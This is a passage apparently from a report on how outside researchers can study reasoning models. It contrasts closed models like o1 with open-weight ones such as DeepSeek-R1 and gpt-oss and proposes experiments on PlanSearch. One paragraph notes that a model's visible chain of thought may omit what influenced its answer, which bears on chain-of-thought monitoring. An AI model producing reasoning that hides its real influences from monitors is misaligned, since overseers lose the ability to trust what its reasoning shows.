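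Users also can't turn off reasoning on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers therefore can't run these models with and without internal reasoning, which would be the most direct way to measure what it adds. A low effort setting is only a partial substitute because the model may still reason.

OpenRouter is a service that offers models from many companies. Its guide *Reasoning Tokens* says that most of them return their reasoning text and names OpenAI's o-series as an exception.

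A few government evaluators get access to models before release. The British and American AI safety institutes tested o1 this way and published a joint report in December 2024. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since run tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt, more than most university groups could afford. But early access doesn't necessarily include the raw chain of thought. The institutes also focus on dangerous capabilities, so their work may not answer questions about stacking.

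### What open models can and can't replace

Open-weight reasoning models remove most of these obstacles, though running them still costs money. Anyone with suitable hardware can download DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss, choose the sampling settings, and read and count every token. They can also keep using their copy if the developer stops offering the model.

Researchers can also intervene in the reasoning, as Yang and Muennighoff et al. did, or compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. Outsiders couldn't do any of this with o1.

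An open model would allow a much better test of the PlanSearch question. A researcher could run gpt-oss-120b on problems hard enough that it still fails many of them, tune repeated sampling first, and generate thousands of programs with each method. They could use PlanSearch's original prompts, or test both the original and reworded prompts to see whether the rewording matters.

To help explain the result, the researcher could then check the visible chains to see whether the model ignored the observations in the prompt, or followed them and still reached the same ideas as ordinary samples. They could also replace the observations with ones from another problem, as Labiad and colleagues did with concepts, and see whether the results changed.

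Reading the chain of thought isn't enough to show what influenced the answer, because the text may leave something out. OpenAI's case for monitoring the chain depended on it being "faithful and legible", but R1-Zero's mixed-language chains weren't always legible. Editing a step and rerunning the rest gives stronger evidence than reading about whether the step affected the answer.

Outside researchers can use open models to study general questions about reasoning models, such as whether rewarding correct answers can produce self-correction, or how accuracy changes with longer reasoning chains. If several open models gained little from PlanSearch for the same reason, that reason would probably apply to o1-mini too.

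Researchers can't use open models to find out how OpenAI trained o1, what units are missing from OpenAI's chart, what the summaries of o1's reasoning left out, or whether o1 pro mode ran several attempts in parallel. OpenAI's gpt-oss is useful for experiments, but it isn't a copy of o1. It appeared almost a year after o1-preview, and OpenAI didn't release its training data or full training method.
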